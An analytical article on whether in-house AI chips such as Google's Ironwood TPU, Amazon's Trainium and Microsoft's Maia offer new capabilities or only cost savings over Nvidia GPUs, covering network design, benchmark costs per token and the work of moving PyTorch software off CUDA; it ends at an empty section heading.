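A scale-up network is the set of fast links that lets a group of chips work almost as one. Nvidia's NVL72 rack joins 72 GPUs through switches that can carry data between any two of them. Google's Ironwood pod joins 9,216 TPUs without such switches. Each chip connects directly to six neighbours, and data for a more distant chip passes through the chips in between.

The basic unit is a cube of 4 × 4 × 4 chips, which fills one rack. Links also connect opposite faces of the cube, so every row of chips forms a ring, an arrangement called a torus. Data can travel either way around a ring, so reaching any chip in a ring of 16 takes at most 8 steps, or hops, compared with up to 15 in a straight line.

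Google builds larger groups with optical circuit switches, in which tiny mirrors direct light from one fibre to another. A cube has 16 links on each of its six faces, or 96 in all, and these run to 48 optical switches. The mirrors can send a cube's outgoing light back to its own opposite face, so that the cube works alone, or to another cube, so that the two form a longer torus. The cubes can be anywhere in the pod, and the switches can replace a failed cube with a spare without anyone moving a cable. The mirrors set up fixed paths before a job starts, whereas Nvidia's switches direct each message separately.

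Few jobs use the whole pod. Google supports groups of 4 to 2,048 chips, called slices, and Patel and colleagues say that customers often use thousands of chips at a time but may rarely use all 9,216. The main problem is reliability. An Ironwood pod has 2,304 host computers, each controlling four TPUs. If each host works 99.9% of the time and failures are independent, all 2,304 work at once only about 10% of the time. The 512 hosts in a 2,048-chip slice all work at once about 60% of the time. Jouppi and colleagues note that a pod can run four of these "popular" slices and keep 16 cubes in reserve.

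Even so, 2,048 chips is 28 times as many as 72, which affects how developers can divide a model. Tensor parallelism gives each chip a piece of every matrix, and the chips combine their partial results at every layer. Expert parallelism puts different experts on different chips and sends each token to the experts selected for it. Both require fast links. Pipeline parallelism gives each group of chips a few whole layers, and each group passes its output to the next. This needs much less communication, but groups can stand idle while they wait for work.

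Before the NVL72, Nvidia's fastest links typically joined only eight GPUs. Ibarra and colleagues say that developers had to use pipeline parallelism for any model too large for those eight, but could spread a model the size of DeepSeek V3 across a whole TPU pod without it. They also say that Ironwood supports forms of expert parallelism that the NVL72 can't.

Of these differences, that one comes closest to a computation that GPUs can't do. But it concerns how the work is divided, and the model can produce the same output when developers divide it another way. Seventy-two of Nvidia's 288-gigabyte GPUs have about 20.7 terabytes of memory, while 2,048 Ironwoods have nearly 400. At one byte per weight, a model with 10 trillion weights fits in either for inference. Training takes several times as much memory, so developers using GPUs would have to spread the model across several racks connected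 by slower links. This takes time and engineering effort, but developers do it routinely. *How to Use GPT-6 Astra, the OpenAI Model Jensen Huang Called AGI* (Beliūnas, 2026) reports that Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia systems.

Google's largest jobs are also too big for its scale-up network. The company trained Gemini 2.5 on several pods of 8,960 TPUs each, in more than one data centre, using data parallelism. Each pod processes different text, and the pods then combine their adjustments to the weights. Jouppi and colleagues report that 93% of the system's time went into useful training.

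A large torus also has relatively little bandwidth between its two halves. The links across the middle of an Ironwood pod carry 76,800 gigabytes a second in each direction. If all 4,608 chips on one side sent data to the other side at once, each would get about 17 gigabytes a second, although its six links can carry 600. The longest route takes 32 hops. Developers therefore try to keep most traffic between neighbours. That is harder with a very sparse model, whose tokens may need experts anywhere in the group, and this may be one reason Patel thinks OpenAI's models suit GPUs better. However, Ibarra and colleagues say that for small messages of this kind within a slice, their own tests often found lower delays on the torus than on Nvidia's switched network.

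### SparseCore

Google's TPUs include SparseCore, a set of small processors that Jouppi and colleagues believe to be unique to TPUs. It uses about 5% of the chip's area and power. Google built it for the recommendation models behind its advertisements, search results and videos. These models keep a very large table with a list of numbers, called an embedding, for each item. To make a recommendation, the chip must fetch a few rows scattered across the table, which may be spread over the memory of many chips. A matrix unit doesn't help with this, because the job is almost entirely finding and moving data. Recommendation models still accounted for about a quarter of the work on Google's TPU v4 in 2022.

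As language models became dominant, Google found other uses for SparseCore. It now collects the tokens meant for each expert and adds up results from different chips while the matrix unit does other work. Ibarra and colleagues report that moving one of these operations to SparseCore and using faster links within each chip raised throughput by 4% to 14% in tests with long prompts and short answers, and by 26% in a test with short prompts and long answers.

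These are useful gains in speed, but SparseCore isn't essential even on a TPU. Some exchanges ran more slowly on it, so Google's software now keeps small ones on the main core. For small batches, engineers found it quicker to sort tokens by multiplying them by a matrix of zeros and ones, which raised throughput by 7.3% with 64 requests running at once. In TPU 8i, Google replaced SparseCore with a different unit. GPUs do SparseCore's jobs on their ordinary cores, so the evidence for it is about efficiency rather than a new capability.

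### Separate chips for training and inference

Google's eighth-generation training chip, TPU 8t, keeps the torus and extends it to 9,600 chips. It also keeps SparseCore, which Google Cloud recommends for models with large embedding tables. The inference chip, TPU 8i, has a new network called Boardfly.

Boardfly reduces the number of hops. In a torus of 8 × 8 × 16 chips, the longest route takes 4 + 4 + 8 = 16 hops. Boardfly links the four chips on each board directly to one another, links each board to the other seven in its group, and joins the groups with further links. Ibarra and colleagues put the longest route at about seven hops for a network of similar size. According to Google's *Our eighth generation TPUs*, the company also doubled the speed of the links to 19.2 terabits a second, and a new unit for combining results cuts delays within the chip by up to a factor of five.

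Short routes between chips matter more in inference because a model has to finish one token before it starts the next. If a model exchanges data 100 times per token and each exchange takes 10 microseconds less, it saves a millisecond per token. For a model that generates 200 tokens a second, this would cut the time per token from 5 milliseconds to 4 and raise the speed to 250 tokens a second. A user would notice the faster speed, but the answer would be the same. For inference, Google has moved closer to Nvidia's approach, in which any two chips are a short distance apart.

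The two chips' roles overlap more than their names suggest. TPU 8tx uses the same silicon as the 8t, but Tom's Hardware lists its purposes as secure inference and small-scale training. Google gave it the Boardfly network and a different host processor without designing a new chip. A company that controls the whole system can make such changes fairly quickly, which may be worth a good deal commercially, but they don't give the 8tx any kind of arithmetic that the 8t lacks.

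### Do the best models track the chip?

Another way to test for a new capability is to check whether models trained on one type of chip have an ability that models trained on other chips keep failing to match.

Taken alone, the evidence from November 2025 seemed to favour in-house chips and might have suggested that GPUs were holding OpenAI back. Patel and colleagues called Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5 the two best models in the world. Google had trained Gemini 3 entirely on TPUs, and Anthropic had trained Opus 4.5 on several kinds of chip, including TPUs. Patel and colleagues also reported that OpenAI, which relied mainly on Nvidia, had not completed a full-scale initial training run for a widely released frontier model since GPT-4o in May 2024.

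That pattern didn't last. In September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which it had trained on Nvidia hardware. Beliūnas reports that Astra matched Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on a coding index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, at less than half the cost per task. Astra also scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. Less is known about the hardware behind Fable 5. Patel said on the day of Fable 5's release that Anthropic mostly trains on TPUs and serves its models largely on Trainium and GPUs, but this described the company's general practice, not Fable 5 specifically.

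Google's record may be the most informative, because the company kept using TPUs while its standing changed. *轮到谷歌踩油门了！Gemini 4泄漏、TPU上天、工程师因「太快」辞职* (田, 2026) reports that Google had planned to release Gemini 3.5 Pro in June 2026 but didn't, and had turned its attention to Gemini 4 by September. SemiAnalysis had judged that Gemini was falling behind, then publicly apologised to Google after the Gemini 4 models came out in the autumn. *给 Gemini 道歉，请自觉排队* (ifanr, 2026) attributes the recovery to changes in Google DeepMind's organisation, its allocation of computing power, its long-term research, and later-stage training on real engineering tasks. Patel said that Google had optimised Gemini 3 for the Trillium TPU and was optimising its successor for the newer Ironwood, but a newer chip can't explain why Google fell behind between those two models.

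Speed doesn't separate the two kinds of chip either, since both can support a much faster service. Nvidia's Harris (2026) reports in *How NVIDIA GPUs Help Accelerate OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra Ultrafast* that OpenAI's fastest version of Astra, which runs on Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs, generates tokens up to eight times as fast as the standard mode. Amazon's decode chip gives Ergo a gain of about five and a half times. The two companies started from different models and baselines, so the figures don't show which hardware is faster.

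The MLPerf Training benchmark offers a more controlled comparison. It measures how long each system takes to train a given model to a required level of quality. Google (2026) published ten results in the latest round, covering both Ironwood and Nvidia's Grace Blackwell GPUs. Systems can differ in time and cost, but the benchmark can't show that one of them produces a more capable model, because they all have to meet the same quality standard.

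The comparison between frontier models has several weaknesses. There are only a few leading developers, and they differ in data, researchers, training methods and budget. Google is the only one of the three that trains its main models on a single family of in-house chips, so outsiders can't separate the effect of the TPU from the effects of those other differences. Anthropic uses a mixture of chips, so its models are weak evidence for either side. A test on which a model scores 98% also leaves little room to detect a further advantage.

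Developers also choose models that their chips run well, so comparing finished models can't reveal an idea that a laboratory abandoned because it ran too slowly on the available hardware. The record can rule out a large and lasting advantage in the abilities that people now test, but it can't rule out that another chip could have led to different research.

The effect of the type of chip is also hard to separate from the effect of the amount of computing power, because a developer that pays less for each chip can buy more of them and train a larger model or run more experiments.

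## What an in-house chip saves

The saving from an in-house chip starts with what Nvidia charges above its costs. NVIDIA reported a gross margin of 74.8% for the quarter that ended in October 2026. Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the cost of making the products, so Nvidia spent about 25 cents on production for every dollar it took in. The mark-up follows from the margin:

price / cost = 1 / (1 − gross margin)

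At a 75% margin, the price is four times cost (1 / 0.25). Nvidia expects a margin of 71–72% in the following quarter, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), which would make the price about 3.5 times cost. These figures cover the whole company, but data-centre products accounted for $107.6 billion of its $115.8 billion in revenue, so the margin on AI systems is probably similar.

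### What replaces Nvidia's margin

A hyperscaler that develops its own chip still pays a mark-up to a firm like Broadcom or Marvell. Philpot and San Miguel's *The AI ASIC Market, Part 1* puts Broadcom's gross margin at 78.6%, higher than Nvidia's. That figure includes Broadcom's business software, which usually has higher margins than hardware, so it doesn't show what Broadcom makes on a TPU. Patel and colleagues describe the TPU margin as hefty but significantly lower than Nvidia's.

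They also point out that Nvidia earns its margin on the whole system, including the CPUs, switches, network cards, memory and cables. Broadcom earns its margin mainly on the TPU itself. In a hypothetical example, a system's parts cost $10,000 per AI chip, including $4,000 for the chip. A supplier with a 75% margin on everything charges $40,000. If the supplier takes the same 75% margin on the chip alone and the buyer gets the other parts at cost, the price is $16,000 + $6,000 = $22,000, which is 45% less.

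Electricity and buildings cost much the same whoever designed the chip, so an in-house chip reduces the total cost of ownership (TCO) by a smaller percentage than the purchase price. In November 2025, Patel and colleagues estimated that an Ironwood TPU cost Google about 44% less to own and run than a GB200, a Blackwell GPU in an NVL72 rack. They estimated that customers who rent Ironwoods from Google would save up to 30% compared with the GB200 and 41% compared with the newer GB300. The 44% figure comes from SemiAnalysis's cost model, although Tom's Hardware later attributed it to Google.

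Patel and colleagues thought Anthropic was paying about $1.60 an hour for each rented Ironwood. Combined with their percentages, this implies hourly costs of about $2.29 for a GB200, $2.71 for a GB300 and $1.28 for an Ironwood that Google uses itself. On these figures, Google would earn 32 cents an hour from renting a chip to Anthropic, while Anthropic would save 69 cents compared with a GB200. A large customer can therefore get more of the saving than the chip's owner. Anthropic's price was at the low end of those SemiAnalysis had heard, so smaller customers probably save less.

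The estimates are at least consistent with one another. Patel and colleagues valued the rental of 600,000 Ironwoods at $42 billion, or $70,000 each, enough for almost exactly five years at $1.60 an hour. They valued the 400,000 that Anthropic was buying outright at about $10 billion in finished racks, or $25,000 each, which is 57 cents an hour over five years. The rest of the $1.60 has to cover electricity, housing, financing, upkeep and Google's profit.

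### How many chips pay for a design

Against the saving on each chip, the owner has to set the cost of designing it. That cost is roughly the same whether the company installs a thousand chips or a million, so the design pays for itself only above a certain number:

break-even volume = fixed design cost / saving per chip

By the estimates above, Google saves about $1 per chip-hour compared with a GB200, or about $35,000 per chip over four years of continuous use. Philpot and San Miguel, who write for a bitcoin-mining site, say that a custom chip costs between $10 million and more than $100 million to design, but give no source. At $100 million, Google would need to use about 2,900 chips for those four years to recover the design cost, which is less than a third of the chips in one Ironwood pod.

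This figure is probably far too low for a leading AI chip. The owner also has to pay for software and failed designs, and pay again for each new generation. Nvidia's operating expenses, which include research, sales and administration, were $9.2 billion in the quarter. If a hyperscaler's chip programme cost a tenth as much, or about $3.7 billion a year, the company would have to install about 105,000 chips a year to recover the cost.

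Google would still pass that test easily on Anthropic's order alone. Amazon probably would too, although its chips are smaller and each should save less. Nvidia spreads its design costs over so many chips that all its operating expenses come to only 8% of revenue. This gives it an advantage in design cost, but a small one compared with a fourfold mark-up.

A chip programme that never reaches volume can fail to recover its design cost. According to Tom's Hardware, Microsoft's first AI chip, Maia 100, never ran production AI services at scale, so it saved Microsoft little to offset that cost. Its successor was about six months late, partly because OpenAI asked for design changes. Tesla, which buys much less computing than a hyperscaler, closed its Dojo chip project in 2025 after several years of work.

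The calculation for Google also assumes that one Ironwood does the work of one GB200. If an Ironwood did only 80% of that work, Google would need 1.25 of them to replace each GPU, at a cost of $1.60 an hour. The saving would shrink from $1.01 to $0.69 an hour, and it would fall to zero if an Ironwood did only 56% of the work.

### Cost per useful operation

How much work a chip does depends partly on its utilisation, often called MFU (model FLOP utilisation). This is the share of the chip's peak arithmetic rate that a model actually uses. It goes into the cost as follows:

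cost per useful operation = TCO per hour / (peak rate × utilisation)

Patel and colleagues used this measure to compare Anthropic's rented Ironwoods with GB300s for training. They assumed 40% utilisation on Ironwood and 30% on the GB300. Tom's Hardware gives peak FP8 rates of 4.61 petaflops for Ironwood and about 5 for Blackwell, where a petaflop is 1,000 TFLOPS. (GPUs in NVL72 racks have a slightly higher rating than the B300 in the earlier table.) The cost of one useful petaflop, sustained for an hour, is then:

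Ironwood: $1.60 / (4.61 × 0.40) = $0.87

GB300: $2.71 / (5.0 × 0.30) = $1.81

Ironwood comes out 52% cheaper, as Patel and colleagues reported. The two chips cost the same when Ironwood's utilisation is 1.60 / (4.61 × 1.81), or about 19%. Patel and colleagues put the break-even utilisation at about 15% for Google, which pays less per hour.

| Ironwood utilisation | Cost per useful petaflop-hour | Compared with a GB300 at 30% |
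|---|---|---|
| 40% | $0.87 | 52% cheaper |
| 30% | $1.16 | 36% cheaper |
| 25% | $1.39 | 23% cheaper |
| 19% | $1.83 | about equal |
| 15% | $2.31 | 28% dearer |
| 10% | $3.47 | 92% dearer |

Most of the 52% saving comes from the lower hourly price. Ironwood would still be 36% cheaper at equal utilisation, and the rest of the saving comes from the assumed difference in utilisation (40% versus 30%).

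Patel and colleagues give two reasons to expect such a gap. First, Anthropic employs former Google compiler engineers, who can write low-level programs for its own models. Second, peak ratings for GPUs are inflated, because Nvidia and AMD calculate them from the highest clock speed a chip can reach, even if its power supply can't sustain it. In tests with matrix multiplications chosen to run as fast as possible, Nvidia's Hopper chips reached about 80% of their rating, Blackwell chips reached 70% to 80%, and AMD's MI300 series reached 50% to 70%. Google made TPUs mostly for itself, so it had less reason to advertise a rate that its chips couldn't sustain.

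The second reason is fairly strong, since it comes from measurements. The first makes the comparison less even, because the 30% is a rule of thumb for GPU training in general, while the 40% is what Patel and colleagues believe an unusually skilled customer can achieve on TPUs. The same engineers might do better than 30% on GPUs. If a GPU team reached 50% and a TPU team only 30%, Ironwood would be about 7% more expensive. The formula also leaves out the cost of moving and tuning the software.

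The formula counts only arithmetic, so it suits training better than inference, where decode depends on memory speed. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) therefore compares chips for inference by their memory and the links between chips, as well as their arithmetic.

Ironwood's advantage changes when the same hourly costs are divided by memory bandwidth or capacity instead. A rented Ironwood is about 36% cheaper than a GB300 per unit of memory bandwidth, but only about 10% cheaper per gigabyte of memory, because the GB300 has 288 gigabytes and Ironwood has 192. A company that serves very long conversations needs a lot of memory for stored results, so it might save much less than one that trains models.

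### Measuring the cost of a token

SemiAnalysis's InferenceX test measures how many tokens different chips produce when they serve the same open model, so there is no need to assume a utilisation rate. Dividing a chip's hourly cost by the number of tokens it produces in an hour gives its cost per token.

How much an in-house chip saves depends heavily on how fast users need answers. SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* distinguish interactivity, the tokens per second each user receives, from throughput, the tokens per second each chip produces for all its users combined. Putting more users on a chip raises throughput and lowers the cost per token, but each user waits longer. Chips therefore have to be compared at the same speed per user.

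Ibarra and colleagues published the first independent TPU results on this benchmark in September 2026. They ran Qwen3.5 397B, an open model from Alibaba, on Ironwood and on Nvidia's B200 and B300. All the chips used FP8, with prompts of about 8,000 tokens and answers of about 1,000. The tests used aggregated serving, in which each group of chips handles both prefill and decode. The alternative, disaggregated serving, gives each phase its own chips so the operator can tune each phase separately.

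| | Ironwood | B200 | B300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per million tokens at 100 tokens/s per user | $0.181 | $0.222 | $0.276 |
| Cost per million tokens at a 20-second median response | $0.098 | $0.106 | $0.132 |
| Tokens/s per chip at 20 tokens/s per user | 9,364 | 8,903 | 8,925 |
| Mean wait for the first token at that point | 5.41 s | 3.75 s | 2.40 s |

At 100 tokens a second per user, Ironwood cost 19% less than the B200 and 34% less than the B300. It did best at 20 tokens a second, where it produced 50% more tokens per dollar than the B200. This result is the source of the article's headline figure, and it means the same tokens cost about a third less. However, users waited longest for their first token on Ironwood, so many chatbot companies would avoid the cheapest operating point.

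The lower cost comes mainly from the price of the chip. The published ratios imply that a buyer pays about $1.21 an hour to own and run an Ironwood, $1.73 for a B200 and $2.26 for a B300. The ratios also imply that, at 100 tokens a second per user, Ironwood produced about 14% fewer tokens than the B200 but cost 30% less per hour. SemiAnalysis measured the throughput but estimated the hourly costs with a model that only subscribers can see in full. If an Ironwood cost 23% more than the model assumes, its cost advantage over the B200 at this speed would disappear.

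The B200 is also a fairer comparison here than the B300. The two have the same FP8 rate and memory bandwidth, and their throughput was almost identical at 20 tokens a second. Buyers of the B300 pay extra for more memory and faster FP4 arithmetic, but this test made little use of either.

Ironwood also benefited from extra engineering work. Google chose Qwen3.5 as the first model for its new serving software, and engineers spent hundreds of hours tuning it for the TPU. Ibarra and colleagues think it makes sense for Google to start with models that suit the hardware, but that makes Qwen3.5 a poor guide to how an arbitrary model would perform. Although SemiAnalysis published the test, it was also working with Google on further improvements, so the test wasn't fully independent.

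### Where Nvidia came out ahead

Nvidia's GPUs produced more tokens per chip over most of the range in the September test. A company short of space or networking equipment might care more about that than about the cost per token. The B200 was also cheaper than Ironwood at a median response time of around 30 seconds, although Ironwood was cheaper again at longer times.

Nvidia won more clearly in FP4. FP4 numbers are half the size of FP8 numbers, so a Blackwell GPU calculates faster and reads less data per weight, but the answers are slightly worse. Ironwood has no circuits for FP4 arithmetic, so Ibarra and colleagues treated FP8 against FP8 as the fair comparison. But a buyer who finds the FP4 answers good enough has no reason to limit the GPU to FP8, and for that buyer the GPU was cheaper.

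GB300 racks with disaggregated serving also delivered about 30% more performance per dollar than Ironwood at mid-range response times. Ibarra and colleagues called this comparison "apples to bananas" because the TPU software available to outsiders couldn't yet run disaggregated serving well. They predicted the gap would close within a few months.

Shan, Ibarra and Quilici (2026), in *The Iron(wood) Throne*, reported in November that Ironwood with disaggregated serving beat the GB300 in FP8 at every speed they tested on Qwen3.5. They used AgentX, a benchmark that imitates AI agents, with long inputs and many exchanges in each session. Ironwood also matched the GB300 running in FP4. Nvidia's engineers then worked nights and weekends on a new FP4 submission, but for outside customers their first attempt was still 1.64 times worse per dollar than Ironwood over most of the range. Shan and colleagues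 think Nvidia could regain a slight lead in FP4 with more work.

They also tested three other models:

- On GLM-5.2, Ironwood in FP8 produced 1.2 to 2.7 times as many tokens per dollar as the B200, the B300 and AMD's MI355X, at speeds from 60 to 300 tokens a second per user. Nvidia's GPUs still won in FP4.
- On Kimi K3, it produced 1.15 to 2.5 times as many as the GB200, B200, B300 and MI355X, and was competitive with the GB300.
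- On Meta's Muse Spark Open, it was competitive even though Meta had designed the model for GPUs.

The last of these results is good evidence against the idea that TPUs are cheap only for models designed for them. But between September and November, better software alone reversed a 30% deficit on the same hardware. Any one of these results may therefore reflect recent programming effort as much as the chips themselves.

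Google's Trillium TPU was the most expensive of three chips in an earlier test by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, which served Llama 3.3 70B at 30 tokens a second and divided each chip's rental price by its throughput. According to aigazine, a million tokens cost $1.06 on Nvidia's H100, $2.24 on AMD's MI300X and $5.13 on the TPU. Patel and colleagues objected that the TPU software was only months old, and that no major customer pays the Google list price of $2.70 an hour that Artificial Analysis used.

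Price alone is unlikely to account for the result, because Google would have had to cut Trillium's rental price by nearly 80%, to about 56 cents an hour, to match the H100. Immature software, which Google has since improved, must explain a good part of the gap. Still, the test probably gave a fair picture of what a small customer faced at the time, with public software and no power to negotiate.

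### What the chips' owners report

Amazon, Microsoft and Google publish their own comparisons, which omit much of the detail in InferenceX. Philpot and San Miguel report Amazon's claim for Trainium2, and Tom's Hardware reports Microsoft's and Google's claims.

| Chip | Who measured | Compared with | Published claim | The same claim as a cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Trainium2 | Amazon | "Equivalent" Nvidia GPUs, model not named | Up to 50% savings on inference | Up to 50% lower |
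| Microsoft Maia 200 | Microsoft | Best hardware already in its fleet, not named | 30% better performance per dollar | 23% lower |
| Google Trillium | Google | Nvidia H100 | About 4 times better price-performance | About 75% lower |

Comparisons of chips' value mean little without the details behind them. Google found Trillium about four times better value than an H100, while Artificial Analysis found it almost five times worse. Their results differ nearly twentyfold, so they must have used very different models, software or prices.

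Microsoft's comparison is also hard to interpret because the "best hardware" could be Nvidia's or AMD's. If it is an older GPU, Maia may not save money compared with the one Microsoft would otherwise buy next. The 30% figure is at least modest, and Microsoft has since decided to rely on Maia for much of its own inference, which it would be unlikely to do if it knew the chip was a poor bargain.

Amazon's "up to 50%" is a maximum, so most customers will presumably save less. The favourable comparison of Trainium3 with the GB300 comes from SemiAnalysis. InferenceX had no Trainium results as of early November 2026, though Shan and colleagues said the results would arrive soon.

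The cost formula gives a rough price ceiling for Trainium3. Its peak FP8 throughput is about half the GB300's, so at equal utilisation it would have to cost less than about $1.36 an hour to beat a GB300 at $2.71. For decode, where memory bandwidth matters more, the threshold is about $1.66. At a price between these two thresholds, Trainium3 could be worth buying for inference but would be a poor choice for training.

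### A moving comparison

All these savings are relative to GPUs that Nvidia has begun to replace. Its next system, Vera Rubin NVL72, was shipping to several cloud companies, including Google and Microsoft, by November 2026. *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* (Koparkar, 2026) reports Nvidia's own measurements of DeepSeek V4 Pro on the AgentX workload, in which Rubin produced up to 30 times as many tokens per megawatt as GB300 racks and cut the cost per token by a factor of up to 35.

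SemiAnalysis had not yet reviewed those figures when Koparkar published them in August. In July, it had said that the first Rubin numbers came from the cloud company CoreWeave and that it hadn't verified them. The "up to" figures are also maximums. An old system's total output falls sharply when it has to serve each user very quickly, so a new one can look dozens of times better at those speeds but only a few times better at ordinary ones. In November, NVIDIA (2026) also reported that Rubin led the agent tests in MLPerf Endpoints, another industry benchmark.

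Ironwood could lose its advantage even if Rubin's typical gain is a small fraction of its maximum. The largest lead Shan and colleagues reported for Ironwood was a factor of 2.7, over chips older than Rubin, so a threefold fall in Nvidia's cost per token would reverse it. InferenceX now covers Rubin, but Shan and colleagues highlighted comparisons with Blackwell and AMD chips.

Google's competitor to Nvidia's Rubin GPU is the TPU 8i, which has circuits for 4-bit (FP4) arithmetic. Ibarra and colleagues forecast that it will be competitive with Rubin, but they had no measurements of the 8i. A company that designs its own chip has to commit the design money years before it knows which GPU the chip will compete with or what that GPU will cost.

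## The cost of moving software off Nvidia

A cheaper chip saves money only once a company's models run well on it. The switching cost is the engineering work and delay needed to reach that point, and it depends on how much of the software between the model and the chip has to change.

### Four layers of software

Developers normally describe a model in a framework, a library of ready-made operations such as matrix multiplication. Most use PyTorch, which Meta originally developed. A compiler turns the framework's operations into kernels, the low-level programs that the chip runs. Engineers often write kernels by hand for the operations that take the most time. Once the model is in use, a serving engine such as vLLM or SGLang groups users' requests into batches and manages the key-value cache.

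| Layer | On Nvidia GPUs | On TPUs | What a move requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serving engine | vLLM, SGLang | The same engines, with TPU-specific parts | New hardware-specific parts |
| Framework | PyTorch | PyTorch or JAX | Small changes to the model's code |
| Compiler | Inductor | XLA | A different compiler, which the chip's maker supplies |
| Hand-written kernels | CUDA, Triton | Pallas | Rewriting and retuning |

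Kernels change the most because they depend on details such as the number of cores and how data moves between memories.

### CUDA

CUDA, first released in 2007, is Nvidia's platform for programming its GPUs. It includes a language close to C++, a compiler, and libraries of tuned kernels for common operations. Nvidia's compiler produces code only for Nvidia's chips, so a company that moves to other chips can't reuse the CUDA kernels it has written.

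Most companies have never written a CUDA kernel, but they depend on CUDA indirectly because other people have spent years tuning PyTorch and the serving engines for Nvidia's GPUs. According to Ibarra and colleagues, the developers of vLLM and SGLang concentrate on making each new open model work on Nvidia's chips the day it comes out, while same-day support for AMD's chips is passable.

CUDA also suits the way PyTorch works. In its eager mode, PyTorch performs each operation as soon as the program reaches it, and the GPU runs the matching kernel. Google's compiler, XLA, works best when it can see the whole calculation in advance and matrix sizes stay the same. PyTorch is therefore an awkward fit for TPUs (jifengwu2k, 2026, *PyTorch + CUDA vs. XLA + TPU*).

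When input sizes change, XLA may have to recompile the program. A server that receives prompts of 900, 1,000 and 1,100 tokens could need three compiled programs. It could instead pad every prompt to 2,048 tokens and use one program, but 46% of the positions in even the longest prompt would be padding.

### Google's three attempts

Google has tried three ways of running PyTorch models on TPUs. Lee Howes, an engineering lead at Google, admitted that accessing TPUs through PyTorch "has always been difficult", according to The Stack's *Switching off NVIDIA AI infra could be a lot easier*.

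The first was PyTorch/XLA, which Google introduced in 2020. It delayed PyTorch's operations and collected them into a graph for XLA to compile. The TorchTPU team (2026) acknowledges in *Introducing TorchTPU* that developers had to mark which parts of their code to compile, put up with long compilation times and do without eager mode. PyTorch/XLA also required every chip to run exactly the same program. One process often does a little extra work, such as keeping a log, and developers had to remove such differences, according to Basile, Ko and colleagues (2026) in *TorchTPU*.

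Google then tried translating PyTorch into JAX, its own framework. JAX functions return new values instead of altering existing ones, which makes the whole calculation easier for XLA to analyze. A tool called TorchAX intercepted each PyTorch operation and replaced it with one or more JAX operations, so vLLM could use Google's mature TPU software without anyone having to rewrite every model.

But a serving engine updates its key-value cache at every step, so vLLM had to pass the cache to JAX as an explicit input and get it back as an output. SGLang's TPU version was a separate engine written in JAX. Ibarra and colleagues say these translation layers caused many problems and engineers had to rebuild features that already existed on the PyTorch side.

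TorchTPU, which Google started in mid-2025 with Meta's PyTorch team, makes the TPU an ordinary PyTorch device. In the simplest case, a developer changes "cuda" to "tpu" in one line. TorchTPU supports eager mode, including a faster version that combines several operations before sending them to the chip. Basile and colleagues report that this raises speed by 50% to more than 100%. For the highest speed, developers still compile the whole model with XLA.

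Google published TorchTPU's code on October 20, 2026, as planned. By then, the team had added about 450 PyTorch operations and checked that the 5,000 most downloaded models on Hugging Face would run. Some of Google Cloud's largest customers already use TorchTPU in production.

However, getting a model to run is much easier than making it run fast. The team says that just changing the device name won't give peak speed, because the model's dimensions and operations may suit a GPU better. Engineers still have to write and tune kernels in Pallas, Google's kernel language, although Ibarra and colleagues expect most existing kernels to carry over with small changes.

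Basile and colleagues also advise developers to raise attention head dimensions from 64 to 128 or 256, which avoids padding in the TPU's matrix unit. Companies that train their own models can use this advice, but those serving somebody else's open model have to accept its existing dimensions.

### Amazon's Neuron tools

Neuron, Amazon's software for its chips, has gone through a similar sequence. AWS lists a package from 2019 that compiled fixed graphs for its older Inferentia chips, an XLA-based one from 2022, and now TorchNeuron, which makes Trainium an ordinary PyTorch device. TorchNeuron went into public beta on the same day that Google published TorchTPU.

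TorchNeuron plugs into PyTorch the same way TorchTPU does, and developers replace "cuda" with "neuron" in their code (Bshara, Hundt, Diamant and colleagues, 2026, *Introducing TorchNeuron*). A team that has already removed Nvidia-specific code to try a TPU should therefore find Trainium easier to try as well.

The beta of TorchNeuron, Amazon's PyTorch backend, runs only on Trainium2 and Trainium3. Its compiled mode can't yet handle changing input sizes, so it recompiles for each new size. Amazon and Hugging Face strongly recommend padding inputs and fixing the size of the key-value cache, according to *AWS, Trainium을 CUDA처럼 PyTorch 장치로 쓰는 네이티브 백엔드 TorchNeuron 공개* (2026), a Korean summary of the release.

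Amazon's counterpart to Pallas is the Neuron Kernel Interface (NKI), a Python-based kernel language. According to AWS's *About Neuron Kernel Interface (NKI)*, programmers can work with whole tiles of a matrix or give instructions directly to the hardware. AWS moved NKI out of beta in April 2026 and added a simulator that lets developers test kernels on an ordinary processor. Kothari and colleagues consider kernel writing out of reach for most machine-learning engineers, even with languages like NKI and Pallas.

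### What one model cost to move

The best-documented example is Qwen3.5 397B, on which engineers spent hundreds of hours. Ibarra and colleagues describe much of what they did.

Some layers of Qwen3.5 use a kind of attention that keeps a running summary of the text, and the TPU software had no program for it. Engineers first wrote a plain version in JAX, then a series of faster kernels. The latest is 1.41 times as fast as its predecessor in decode and 1.60 times as fast in prefill. They also found that the software was reserving far too much memory for the summaries. Fixing this freed about 76 gibibytes and raised output by 18% in one test with long answers.

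On a much smaller Qwen model, the software processed the key-value cache in blocks so large that they left almost no room to fetch the next block in advance. Using smaller blocks raised decode speed by 49%. The model had given correct answers with the large blocks too, so a customer might never have noticed the lost speed.

An invented example helps show who can afford this work. Suppose a port takes 500 hours at $200 an hour, or $100,000. At 100 tokens a second per user, Ironwood served Qwen3.5 for about 19% less than a B200. If a B200 costs $1.73 an hour to own and run, that saves about $0.32 for every B200-hour replaced, or $2,800 a year. The number of GPUs a company must replace to recover the cost within a year is:

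$100,000 / $2,800 ≈ 36

A company with eight GPUs would need about four and a half years to recover the cost of moving its software, and by then it would probably be using another model. A company with 10,000 GPUs would save $28 million in the first year. Google's engineers know the TPU well, so outsiders might take ten times as long to move the same software, but even then a company with about 360 GPUs would recover the cost in a year.

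By this estimate, engineering pay alone shouldn't stop a medium-sized company from switching. Delay and uncertainty may matter more. The company can't know how well its model will run until engineers have done much of the work, and tuning can take months that a start-up may not have. Deepgram, which makes speech software, and AWS reported gains on Trainium2 only after months of tuning, according to EconoTimes' *Amazon Plans TorchNeuron Beta to Bring PyTorch to Trainium Chips* (2026).

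### Who switches and who doesn't

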